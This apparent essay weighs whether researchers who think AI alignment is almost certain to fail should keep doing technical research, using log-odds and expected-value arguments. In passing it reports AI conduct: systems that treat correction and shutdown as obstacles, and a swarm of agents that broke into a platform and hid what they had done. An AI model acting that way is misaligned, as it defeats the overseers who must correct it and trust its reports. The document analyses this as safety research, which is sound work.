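# Whether near-certain pessimism about alignment recommends abandoning technical research

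## What near-certain pessimists believe and what they must choose between

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Technical alignment research is the scientific and engineering work on how to build such a system, as opposed to policy work and public campaigning. The problem is most serious for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, because people could no longer check its work or count on stopping it if it went wrong. Some of the people who have worked on alignment longest think it is almost certain that nobody will solve it before somebody builds a superintelligence. If they are right, it is unclear whether anyone should continue the research.

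Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do in a situation unlike its training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides this difficulty into two problems. He describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure that a model that behaves well where people can check does so for reasons that will still hold where they can't.

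Much current research follows from that division. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, hoping to detect misalignment that does not show in its behaviour. Others build "model organisms", models deliberately made misaligned, to test whether a given method finds and fixes the misalignment. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to evaluate output too complicated for people to judge unaided. Control research, which Hubinger treats as a second line of defence, aims to get useful work out of a possibly misaligned model while making sabotage as hard as possible.

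### The pessimists and their figures

Near-certain pessimists assign a probability, or credence, of roughly 95% or more to the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time on the present course. The organization best known for this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads as president. In a post on 1 April 2022, nominally an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He has since objected to quoting a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and pointed out in a later exchange that his 2022 post "at no point tried to give an absolute number" (reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*).

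Some pessimists do give numbers, though mostly for related claims. In *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, the institute's research leadership put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively soon. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist outside MIRI, has given a figure as high as 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

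Soares gave the most recent figure on a podcast, putting the chance that humanity does not have a decade left at more than 50% (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). This is lower than the other figures, but it covers only ten years. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and 55% sure that it will arrive within ten years, would put the chance of extinction in that period at about 52%. Soares also said that he does not think the outcome is inevitable, which is consistent, since governments might still prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

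MIRI argues roughly as follows. Training rewards behaviour that developers can observe, and a system may end up pursuing a different goal that merely coincided with that behaviour during training. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well enough until junk food existed. A system that is good at long projects has to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles, and correction and shutdown are obstacles too. Weak systems cannot take over, so their good conduct in tests is poor evidence of how a system that could take over would behave. The first real test therefore comes with the first system able to take over, and if that system fails the test, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. MIRI also has a low opinion of the institutions involved. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could tell a sound solution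 from a fatal one, because few people are competent to judge proposed solutions and many have reasons to oversell them.

This pessimism depends less on technical difficulty than one might suppose. In *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 post, Soares wrote that he was pessimistic in large part because almost nobody seemed to him to be working on the central difficulties. He called it "flatly false" that his pessimism rested on the problem being extraordinarily hard at the technical level. What a pessimist should do depends on the reason for the pessimism. If neglect explains the bad odds, more work of the right kind is needed. But if nobody can tell good proposals from bad, more work may only produce more proposals.

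### Worried researchers who give much lower figures

Near-certain pessimists are a minority even among people who think AI may kill everyone. In a September 2026 X post, which Shendruk quotes and attacks, Hubinger wrote that he and others at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger's 2025 essay helps explain why his estimate is not 90%. In it, he says most current language models are "pretty well aligned" and the bad behaviour seen so far has been the easy kind, which people can recognise when they look.

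Hubinger does not infer that the rest will be easy. In early 2024 he put a 20–25% chance on catastrophe from training models on long tasks that involve influencing the real world, such as running a company, because this training would reward gathering resources and holding on to power. In late 2025 he still thought this was the most concerning route and said that developers had hardly begun to encounter it. MIRI's argument about goals and obstacles describes nearly the same mechanism. Hubinger and MIRI disagree more about how much weight to give this mechanism than about how things could go wrong.

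Paul Christiano is harder to place. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the now standard method of training models on human feedback. In a November interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the chance of an AI takeover within the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If nearly all of the near-term takeover risk comes from superintelligence, these figures suggest roughly a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, perhaps more. This is a rough inference from loosely stated numbers, and takeover need not mean extinction, but the estimate is still far below 95%. Christiano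 is at least as alarmed as Soares about how soon superintelligence could arrive, but he thinks a good outcome is much more likely than Soares does, even though he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Some people's estimates fall in between. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, wrote in October of "about a 50% chance we all die" (Irving 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

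People who have read the same arguments still reach very different conclusions. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's attempt to understand the institute, lists several sources of disagreement. One is how much to allow for human folly, since rival teams in a hurry may fail at a problem that a careful team could solve. Another is how far good behaviour in training will carry over to much more capable systems. Perhaps the deepest concerns corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. Christiano's relative optimism depends on a version of it, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it is unnatural for any mind powerful enough to matter.

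None of these figures is a measurement. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has said much the same of his own 10–20%. That is a fair objection to treating 95% as knowledge, but a person who puts the chance of doom at 95% still has to work out what she ought to do about it.

### Three probabilities

Discussions of p(doom) conflate at least three questions: whether researchers will solve alignment in time on the present course, whether they could solve it given decades, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A near-certain pessimist is someone who gives the first a very low probability, whatever they think about the other two.

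Take an invented researcher who gives alignment a 1% chance on the present course. She expects superintelligence in about three years, and thinks that today's methods will fail the first time it counts. She gives it 80% if the world were to hold off for fifty years, because she thinks a young science can mature in that span. There is no contradiction, since the two figures describe different circumstances. Her estimate of catastrophe then depends on something that neither figure contains, the chance *h* that governments impose a long halt. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that somebody eventually builds superintelligence either way, and that catastrophe follows exactly when alignment has failed:

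P(catastrophe) = (1 − *h*) × 0.99 + *h* × 0.20

The result is about 95% with a 5% chance of a halt and about 60% with a 50% chance. The difference comes entirely from her opinion of politics, since her opinion of alignment research is the same in both cases.

The simplification also leaves out catastrophes that involve no technical failure. An aligned superintelligence does what its makers intend, but its makers may be at war with one another. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* raises this possibility. "Doom" also varies in meaning. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

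Yudkowsky's position partly resembles the invented researcher's. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him saying in 2023 that alignment is not unsolvable in principle and that he expects people could work it out "with unlimited time and unlimited retries", but that he expects "that we all just die". MIRI also thinks safe designs are possible in principle, perhaps after several generations of researchers. A halt would provide time but not retries, because the first attempt at a real superintelligence would still be a first attempt when the halt ended. Neither statement makes clear how close MIRI's leaders would come to an 80% estimate with more time but only one first attempt. A low estimate would weaken the case for delay as well as the case for research.

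Conditional claims cause another confusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*). One reply, in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, is that developers will use whatever techniques exist by then, so a figure for present techniques could badly overstate the danger. A credence about the present course has to allow for methods not yet invented, so someone who is 99% sure that today's methods would fail is a near-certain pessimist only if she also thinks that better ones will come too late.

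### How little time there may be

Solving alignment "in time" has become more demanding. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a year in which AI agents took over software tasks that take a person hours and Anthropic's Mythos model matched the hacking ability of a nation state. Gioino recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, and extinction became an ordinary news topic. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who had until recently worried more about the climate, observed that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles.

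Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year refers to systems much better than humans at almost everything, including research. MIRI's 2025 statement was vaguer. Its staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Soares's remark about the decade implies that he thinks such AI will more likely than not arrive before the late 2030s. On any of these views, starting a research programme that needs fifteen years means betting that someone will pause AI development.

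A near-certain pessimist who still wants to be of use has, broadly, five courses open:

- Stop technical alignment research, because it is futile or because it does harm.
- Buy time, which means work whose main aim is to delay superintelligence so that others can solve alignment first. MIRI has taken this course itself.
- Bet on long shots, projects that will probably fail but would change the outcome if they worked.
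- Do foundational research: theory of agents, goals and learning, meant to hold for any AI design and to be used later.
- Do fallback work, alignment research meant to have something ready if no pause in AI development is won.

These courses depend on different beliefs. Stopping requires the pessimist to believe that success is unlikely and also either that her own work cannot raise the chance by enough to matter or that the work's drawbacks outweigh the gain. Buying time makes sense if alignment is much more likely with decades of delay than on the present course, and if campaigners can secure that delay. Foundational research also needs the delay, unless the theory develops unexpectedly fast. Whether a long shot needs it depends on the project. Fallback work is for the case where the delay never comes, so its value depends on how far anyone can raise a 1% chance of success and how much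 that increase is worth.

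## How the value of further work depends on the chance of success

The value of a piece of research depends on the difference it makes to the chance of success. A high chance does not make further work valuable, because the project may succeed anyway. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats this comparison as a key step: estimate what will happen with the extra investment and what will happen without it. If *V* is how much better survival is than catastrophe, then

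value of the work = (chance with the work − chance without it) × *V*

The value of further work depends on how much it raises the chance of success. An engineer who joins a team with a 90% chance of success and leaves it at 90% has added nothing. Someone who raises humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence from 1% to 2% has added as much as someone who raises it from 60% to 61%. So even if failure is almost certain, it doesn't follow that more work is pointless. A pessimist who thinks it is pointless must also believe that a very low chance is hard to raise, and there is a serious argument for that.

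### Odds, bits and the S-shaped curve

The argument uses odds instead of percentages. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives the log odds in bits, and adding one bit doubles the odds. A 50% chance is 0 bits, 1% is about −6.6 and 99% is about +6.6. A graph of the chance of success against the log odds is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

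Yudkowsky thinks that effort on a very hard project usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. He argued this in 2017 in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods. Its head doesn't plan to think about security until the prototype works. An investor says that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. A security expert replies that hard work doesn't add ten points to a project like this. The odds against it might be 1,000,000 to 1, and very tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. Both round to a 0.0% chance. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

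The slope of the curve explains the difference. If *L* is the log odds in natural logarithms, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

and differentiating gives

d*p*/d*L* = e^(−*L*) / (1 + e^(−*L*))² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and 0.0099 at a 1% chance, so it is about 25 times as large at 50% as at 1%. Adding a whole bit doubles the odds, which raises the chance from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That gain, *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), is 17 times as large at 50% as at 1%.

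| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 15% | 26.1% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The curve flattens at both ends. On this reckoning, someone who gives alignment a 99% chance of success has even less to gain from another bit than someone who gives it 1%.

### "Dignity" as a measure

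In his post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity as a whole. He placed Earth so deep in the "basement" of the curve that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and he acknowledged that people find it hard to work for a gain like that. He proposed that people instead aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he defined as humanity's log odds of survival. By this measure, a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, however tiny the chance was.

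Because the post was dated April 1, many readers did not know how seriously to take it. A MIRI staff member explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The title announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the last answer said the whole post was an April Fool's joke. The rest gave Yudkowsky's real views, although "0%" meant a very low chance, not literally zero. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity.

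His colleagues did not all share his pessimism. Five of them had answered a survey the year before, putting the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. One more bit, which doubles the odds of success, adds about 16 points for someone who gives humanity a 30% chance and about 2 points for someone who gives it 2%. Colleagues who agreed about the curve could therefore value the same discovery very differently.

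Some critics accepted the measure but disliked its name. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, read the post as advice to maximise the log odds of survival. He was willing to accept that aim, but thought a slogan about dying would depress him and make him worse at pursuing it.

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims but liked the unit, partly because it helps people with very different estimates talk to each other. In his example, a major research breakthrough might cut the risk from 20% to 10% by his own estimate, and from 99% to 98% by Yudkowsky's. Christiano would see ten times as much progress as Yudkowsky in percentage points, but nearly the same amount in bits (about 1.2 versus 1.0). They can therefore agree on how much progress the breakthrough made even though they disagree about how much more is needed.

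### Whether effort buys bits at a steady rate

The table shows the value of a bit at each starting point. Saying that a year of research yields as many bits at 1% as at 50% requires a separate and large assumption.

Cotton-Barratt offers a simple model of problems whose difficulty is unknown. In the model, people solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, *D*, on it, and not at all before. The graph of success against resources is therefore a single step. Because nobody knows beforehand where the step is, the expected chance of success rises smoothly as resources grow. How quickly it rises at any point depends on how likely a person thinks it is that *D* lies near that point.

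Christiano described a version in which the rate is constant. Suppose that alignment research has to reach a certain quality, *D*, and that the quality it actually reaches is *m* plus a random error. Suppose also that the error follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly fatter tails than the familiar normal curve. If *s* measures the spread of the error, then

log odds of success = (*m* − *D*) / *s*

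Each unit that researchers add to *m* adds 1/*s* to the log odds, whatever the value of *D*. A pessimist thinks *D* is higher than an optimist does, but both should expect the same work to raise the log odds by the same amount.

Other bell-shaped distributions give very different results. Take an amount of research just large enough to raise a 50% chance to 66.7%, which is one bit, and apply the same amount to a 1% chance:

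| Distribution of the error | A 1% chance becomes |
|---|---|
| Normal (thin tails) | 2.9% |
| Logistic | 1.98% |
| Cauchy (very fat tails) | 1.02% |

The normal, logistic and Cauchy distributions all start from the same 1% chance of success. The normal suits a pessimist who thinks she knows roughly how hard the problem is and that the field will fall short by a moderate amount. For her, research adds more bits at 1% than it would at 50%. The Cauchy suits a pessimist who thinks the field is nowhere near a solution and that only enormous luck would close the gap. Under the Cauchy, an ordinary contribution adds about 0.02 points, roughly a fiftieth of the logistic figure, and this pessimist has a good argument for doing something else.

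There seems to be no way to choose between these distributions from evidence, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence and so there is no record of how success varied with effort. The calculations below use the logistic curve as a convenient middle case, but it is an assumption that each unit of effort adds the same number of bits.

### Every route to survival faces the same slope

Suppose the logistic curve is about right. A pessimist who puts the chance of success at 1% then gets much less for her effort than she would at 50%. But this reduction applies equally to research, campaigning for a pause and her other options, because she starts from 1% whichever she chooses. If a career in research would add 0.001 bits to humanity's odds and a career in campaigning would add 0.003, campaigning is three times as good at either 1% or 50%, because the slope of the curve multiplies both figures.

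The slope does matter when she compares alignment with work unrelated to AI, such as preventing malaria. At a 50% chance of success, 0.001 bits raises that chance by about 170 in a million, or 1.4 million expected lives if 8 billion people are at risk. At a 1% chance, it adds about seven in a million, or 55,000 expected lives. The 0.001 is invented, and a real researcher might contribute far less. Still, a 25-fold drop could easily change the mind of someone with a good alternative, and Yudkowsky has said that he works a little less hard now than when he thought the odds were near even. Someone who would otherwise save a few hundred lives need not switch, provided she is willing to act on a chance of seven in a million.

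The same curve supports nearly opposite advice in the 2017 dialogue and the 2022 post. In the dialogue, the security expert uses it to argue for triage, saying that the investor should give up on Mr Topaz and, if she can, find a drone company run by somebody better. In the post, Yudkowsky uses it to encourage people to keep going. The advice differs because the investor can back another company, whereas nobody can move to another Earth with better odds. Triage still makes sense when choosing among routes to survival on this Earth. A pessimist who thinks a particular laboratory resembles Mr Topaz's company has a reason to work elsewhere, but not to abandon the goal.

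### Survival that needs both time and a solution

The comparison gets harder when different kinds of work improve different parts of the problem. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, discusses a model that breaks the chance of an extinction into a product of conditional probabilities, beginning with the chance that a disaster originates and the chance that it then scales up. Survival can have the same structure. Take a pessimist who thinks that humanity needs enough time and then also needs a solution:

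P(survival) = P(enough time) × P(solution, given enough time) = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

If campaigners raise the chance of enough time from 5% to 6%, the chance of survival rises from 1% to 1.2%. If researchers instead raise the chance of a solution from 20% to 21%, the chance of survival rises only to 1.05%. The campaigners' point adds four times as much because a gain in either chance is multiplied by the other, and 20% is four times 5%. Researchers would have to raise the chance of a solution to 24% to match it.

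This argument for buying time looks strong, but it has limits. If the chance of a solution were zero no matter how much time people had, extra time wouldn't raise the chance of survival, and its only value would be the years people lived in the meantime. The advantage of buying time also shrinks as campaigners succeed. Once the chance of enough time reaches 20%, adding a percentage point to either factor is worth the same. At 50%, adding a point to the chance of a solution is worth two and a half times as much as adding one to the chance of enough time. Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable. Doubling either factor alone gives a 2% chance of survival, while doubling both gives 4%.

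A more basic difficulty is that a percentage point may not take the same effort to gain in both places. Going from 5% to 6% is an increase of a fifth, while going from 20% to 21% is an increase of only a twentieth. If effort tends to multiply small chances, the four-to-one advantage disappears, because doubling the chance of enough time has the same effect as doubling the chance of a solution. Log odds behave the same way here, because for very small chances they are close to the logarithm of the chance, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

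The product also leaves out the possibility that somebody solves alignment without extra time. The invented researcher of the previous section allowed for this by putting the chance of survival at 1% on the present course and 80% after a long halt. If the chance of a halt is 5%, raising it by one point adds 0.79 points to survival, because survival is 79 points more likely with a halt. Raising the 1% by one point adds 0.95, because it counts only in the 95% of cases where no halt comes. By this measure, research for the present course looks slightly better than campaigning for a halt. But moving from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, a much larger proportional change than moving from 5% to 6%. If she instead compares the effect of one bit, meaning a doubling of the odds, a bit spent on the halt adds 3.6 points and a bit spent on the present course adds 0.9. The ranking reverses although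 her beliefs about AI haven't changed. To choose between the two, she needs to know how far a year of her own work would move each number, which neither comparison measures.

### When the low figure is an average

People who give alignment the same low chance of success can also disagree about why it is low. Two pessimists, Ruth and Clara, might both put the chance at 2%. Ruth thinks the difficulty is well understood and the chance is 2% whatever else turns out to be true. Clara thinks there is a 4% chance that the problem is tractable, in which case people have a 50% chance of solving it in time, and that otherwise they have no chance.

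One more bit raises Ruth's chance of success from 2% to 3.9%, a gain of 1.9 points. For Clara, the bit helps only in the tractable world, where it adds 16.7 points. She gives that world a 1 in 25 chance, so her gain is 0.67 points, about a third of Ruth's. Other things equal, then, a pessimist has less reason to work on the problem if her 2% reflects the hope that she has misjudged it entirely than if she simply expects to lose.

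Other things may not be equal, since the same effort might add more bits in the tractable world. One researcher adds only a small fraction of a bit, so we can compare the value of her work using the slopes, which are 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for Ruth and 0.25 / 25 = 0.01 for Clara. If a month of work adds about twice as many bits in Clara's tractable world as in Ruth's world, Ruth and Clara have equal reason to do it.

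The requirement is stricter for a whole field. Suppose the field's efforts would add one full bit in Ruth's world, a gain of 1.9 points. Clara would need about 5.6 bits in the tractable world to match that. The first bit there is worth 0.67 points to her, but each further bit adds less as the chance of success approaches 100%. Three bits raise it from 50% to 88.9%, which is worth only 1.6 points to her.

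Research might well go further in a tractable world, because experiments on weak systems would probably carry over to strong ones and researchers would learn something from each attempt. However, AI companies would also find the problem easier there, and they have commercial reasons to solve it, so one more researcher might make less difference. This worry applies less to work that companies neglect. Either way, Clara still has to divide by 25. Yudkowsky warns against skipping that step and planning as if the convenient assumption were true.

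Log odds can mislead someone in Clara's position. A chance of zero has log odds of minus infinity, so if she scored her work by its average log odds across the 25 possible worlds, the average would be minus infinity whatever she achieved in the tractable one.

A commenter on the 2022 post gave a less extreme example, a choice between a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better, since it gives 0.55% overall. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the guaranteed 0.5%, so someone who maximised average log odds would turn it down. She might even avoid finding out the result of the toss, because learning it would lower her expected log odds. Averaging the chances first and then converting to log odds avoids the mistake.

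Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a short-term guide, useful while the chance is tiny, and that over the long term people should aim to raise the absolute probability. He compared this to a sensible gambler who expects more bets later. She will refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of ruin. She tries to increase her money by a fraction at a time, just as someone at the bottom of the success curve can try to add one bit at a time. Seven bits would take a 1% chance to 56%. The first adds about one point and the seventh adds 17, so early bits may seem worth more than the points they add, because they bring later ones closer to the steep part of the curve.

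The commenter answered that someone who really expected to keep gaining log odds would already have raised her estimate. This seems right, because a credence of 1% should already include whatever progress a person expects others to make. She can't count that progress again when she values her own bit. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 50 that others will bring the odds to even, and no hope otherwise. Her overall chance is still 1%, but one more bit is now worth 16.7 / 50, or 0.33 points, compared with 0.98 if the chance were a steady 1%. No such spread can raise the value of a bit, because the gain, *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), is a concave function of *p*, so its average over several possible worlds is never higher than its value at the average chance. A pessimist at 1% who hopes for good news therefore can't value a bit at more than 0.98 points unless her work would produce more bits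 in the worlds where the good news arrives.

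## Whether very small chances should guide action at all

A pessimist who keeps working on alignment can point to the stakes. With 8 billion people at risk, adding even a few millionths to the chance of survival saves thousands of lives in expectation. To many people this looks like a trick, because multiplying even a tiny chance by a large enough prize can justify almost anything. Perhaps a sensible person should ignore such chances, even when the expected value is high.

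### Pascal's mugging

The best-known version of this worry comes from Yudkowsky himself. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The threat is almost certainly empty, but there are so many potential victims that multiplying their number by the tiny chance that the threat is real still gives an enormous expected loss. Someone who acts on that calculation will pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why paying would be a mistake.

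*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a multiple of its contents. At first Pascal defends himself well, arguing that the more the man promises, the less likely he is to have the money. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one such day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

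One reply is that other imaginary offers cancel the mugger's. Hiller and Hasan (2023) call this the "many muggers" response in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They argue that if Pascal takes the mugger's story seriously, he should also consider equally far-fetched beings who would reward him for keeping his wallet. This works against the mugger because Pascal has no real evidence about which choice such beings would reward. It works less well against alignment research, since there are ordinary reasons to think that studying a problem makes a solution more likely. Still, a benefit of a few millionths is so small that the total could be negative if the same research also makes dangerous AI arrive slightly sooner.

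In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who claims no magical powers. To get a free pint, he appeals to the minuscule but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. His argument is uncomfortably close to the reasoning of someone who gives up a career for a very small chance of preventing extinction.

### Fanaticism and the cost of rejecting it

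In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. A fanatic funds the physics even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson agrees that this seems wrong but thinks the alternatives are worse.

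One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999² seems better again. Each step gives up a millionth of the remaining probability to save far more lives. After about 14 million steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a million, and the steps can continue until it falls below any given level. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, one must hold that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved makes up for losing another millionth of the probability, or else deny that "better than" is transitive (that an option which beats a second one also beats everything the second one beats). Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous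 Values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless in the fanatic's way, is too timid to accept a tiny extra risk for an enormous gain, or denies transitivity.

Timid views usually cap how much value can count, so additional lives matter less and less as the total grows. Wilkinson objects that the worth of a gamble then depends on how close the world already is to the cap, so a donor might have to find out how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Other timid views ignore any chance below some cut-off, but then an imperceptible difference in probability can outweigh any difference in the prize. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Wilkinson's case and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, and there are serious arguments on both sides in the wider literature. Many pessimists do not have to settle the question, because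 the chances they assign are not that small.

### One researcher's share

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on the same puzzle, objects that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low odds with huge stakes. A 1% chance for humanity is too high for the term to apply. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. He calls treating 1% as zero "clearly foolish", which seems right.

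A single researcher, however, adds only a small part of that 1%. If her career adds 0.001 bits, the invented figure used earlier, her share depends on her pessimism as follows:

| Humanity's chance without her | What she adds to it | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 in a million | 55,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 100 million | 550 |
| 1 in a million | 7 in 10 billion | 5.5 |

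If she could instead save 300 lives by donating to malaria prevention, research has the higher expected value in only the first two rows. At 1 in 100, the case for research doesn't depend on future generations, and her chance of 7 in a million is about 70 billion times the chance Pascal gave his mugger of keeping his promise. At 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a 99.99% chance of doom, the comparison is close, and donating wins if her contribution is half what she supposed. Near-certain pessimism therefore includes positions that favor research and positions that favor donating, and she can't tell which row she is in from a "0%" meant as a figure of speech.

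Someone might still refuse to act on a chance of 7 in a million. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, but the chance that a seat belt will save a driver's life on one short trip is far lower. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to put such projects ahead of everything else at odds of one in a quadrillion.

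Voting is the closest of these comparisons. Suppose that one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and that the better result is worth $500 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth $5,000 to the public in expectation, which easily justifies an hour in a queue. The comparison is imperfect, because a voter's side may well win, whereas the pessimist expects her whole field to fail. Even so, a thousand researchers who each add 0.001 bits would together raise a 1% chance to almost 2%. If each of them followed Buffon and ignored her own share, none would do the research and the chance would stay at 1%. A cut-off therefore makes more sense for a joint effort than for each person's part in it, although someone then has to decide which people belong to the same effort.

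A better reason for hesitation comes from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that people live only once and so cannot count on repeating a long-odds gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that if countless people take such gambles, some of them will succeed. This is a good reply for separate gambles, but alignment researchers are all betting on the same event, and if nobody solves alignment in time, they all fail. That doesn't matter to a pessimist who maximises expected value, but one who wants to be fairly confident of having helped somebody has a reason to work on malaria instead. She would have the same reason to avoid any other long-odds project.

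### Whether high risk makes survival worth less

Another objection gives small chances their full weight but disputes how much success would be worth. Advocates of reducing extinction risk often say that the work has astronomical value because humanity's future could be very long. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that people who think the risk is high should expect a short future, even if humanity survives the present danger.

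His simple model assumes that each century humanity survives is worth *v* and that each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to 4*v*, and at 0.1% it comes to 999*v*.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, which add up to *v*/*r*. So

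value of the cut = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human existence, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Pessimism does lower the value of cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, since each point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century of human existence and *r* is the risk per century.

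If the risk is 99% in every century, as a near-certain pessimist might believe, raising the chance of surviving this one from 1% to 2% is worth only about 0.01*v*, or one year of human existence. Assuming that later centuries will be better does not raise this value much. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when *r* is 20% and 50 centuries when *r* is 0.2%.

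The model does not undermine the table of expected lives, because the table counted only people alive now. A year of existence for all of humanity is an enormous good by any ordinary standard, and Thorstad grants that his argument does little against projects already justified by their benefits to living people. He is arguing against the further claim that reducing the risk matters astronomically more than anything else.

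### Whether AI pessimists can expect safety afterwards

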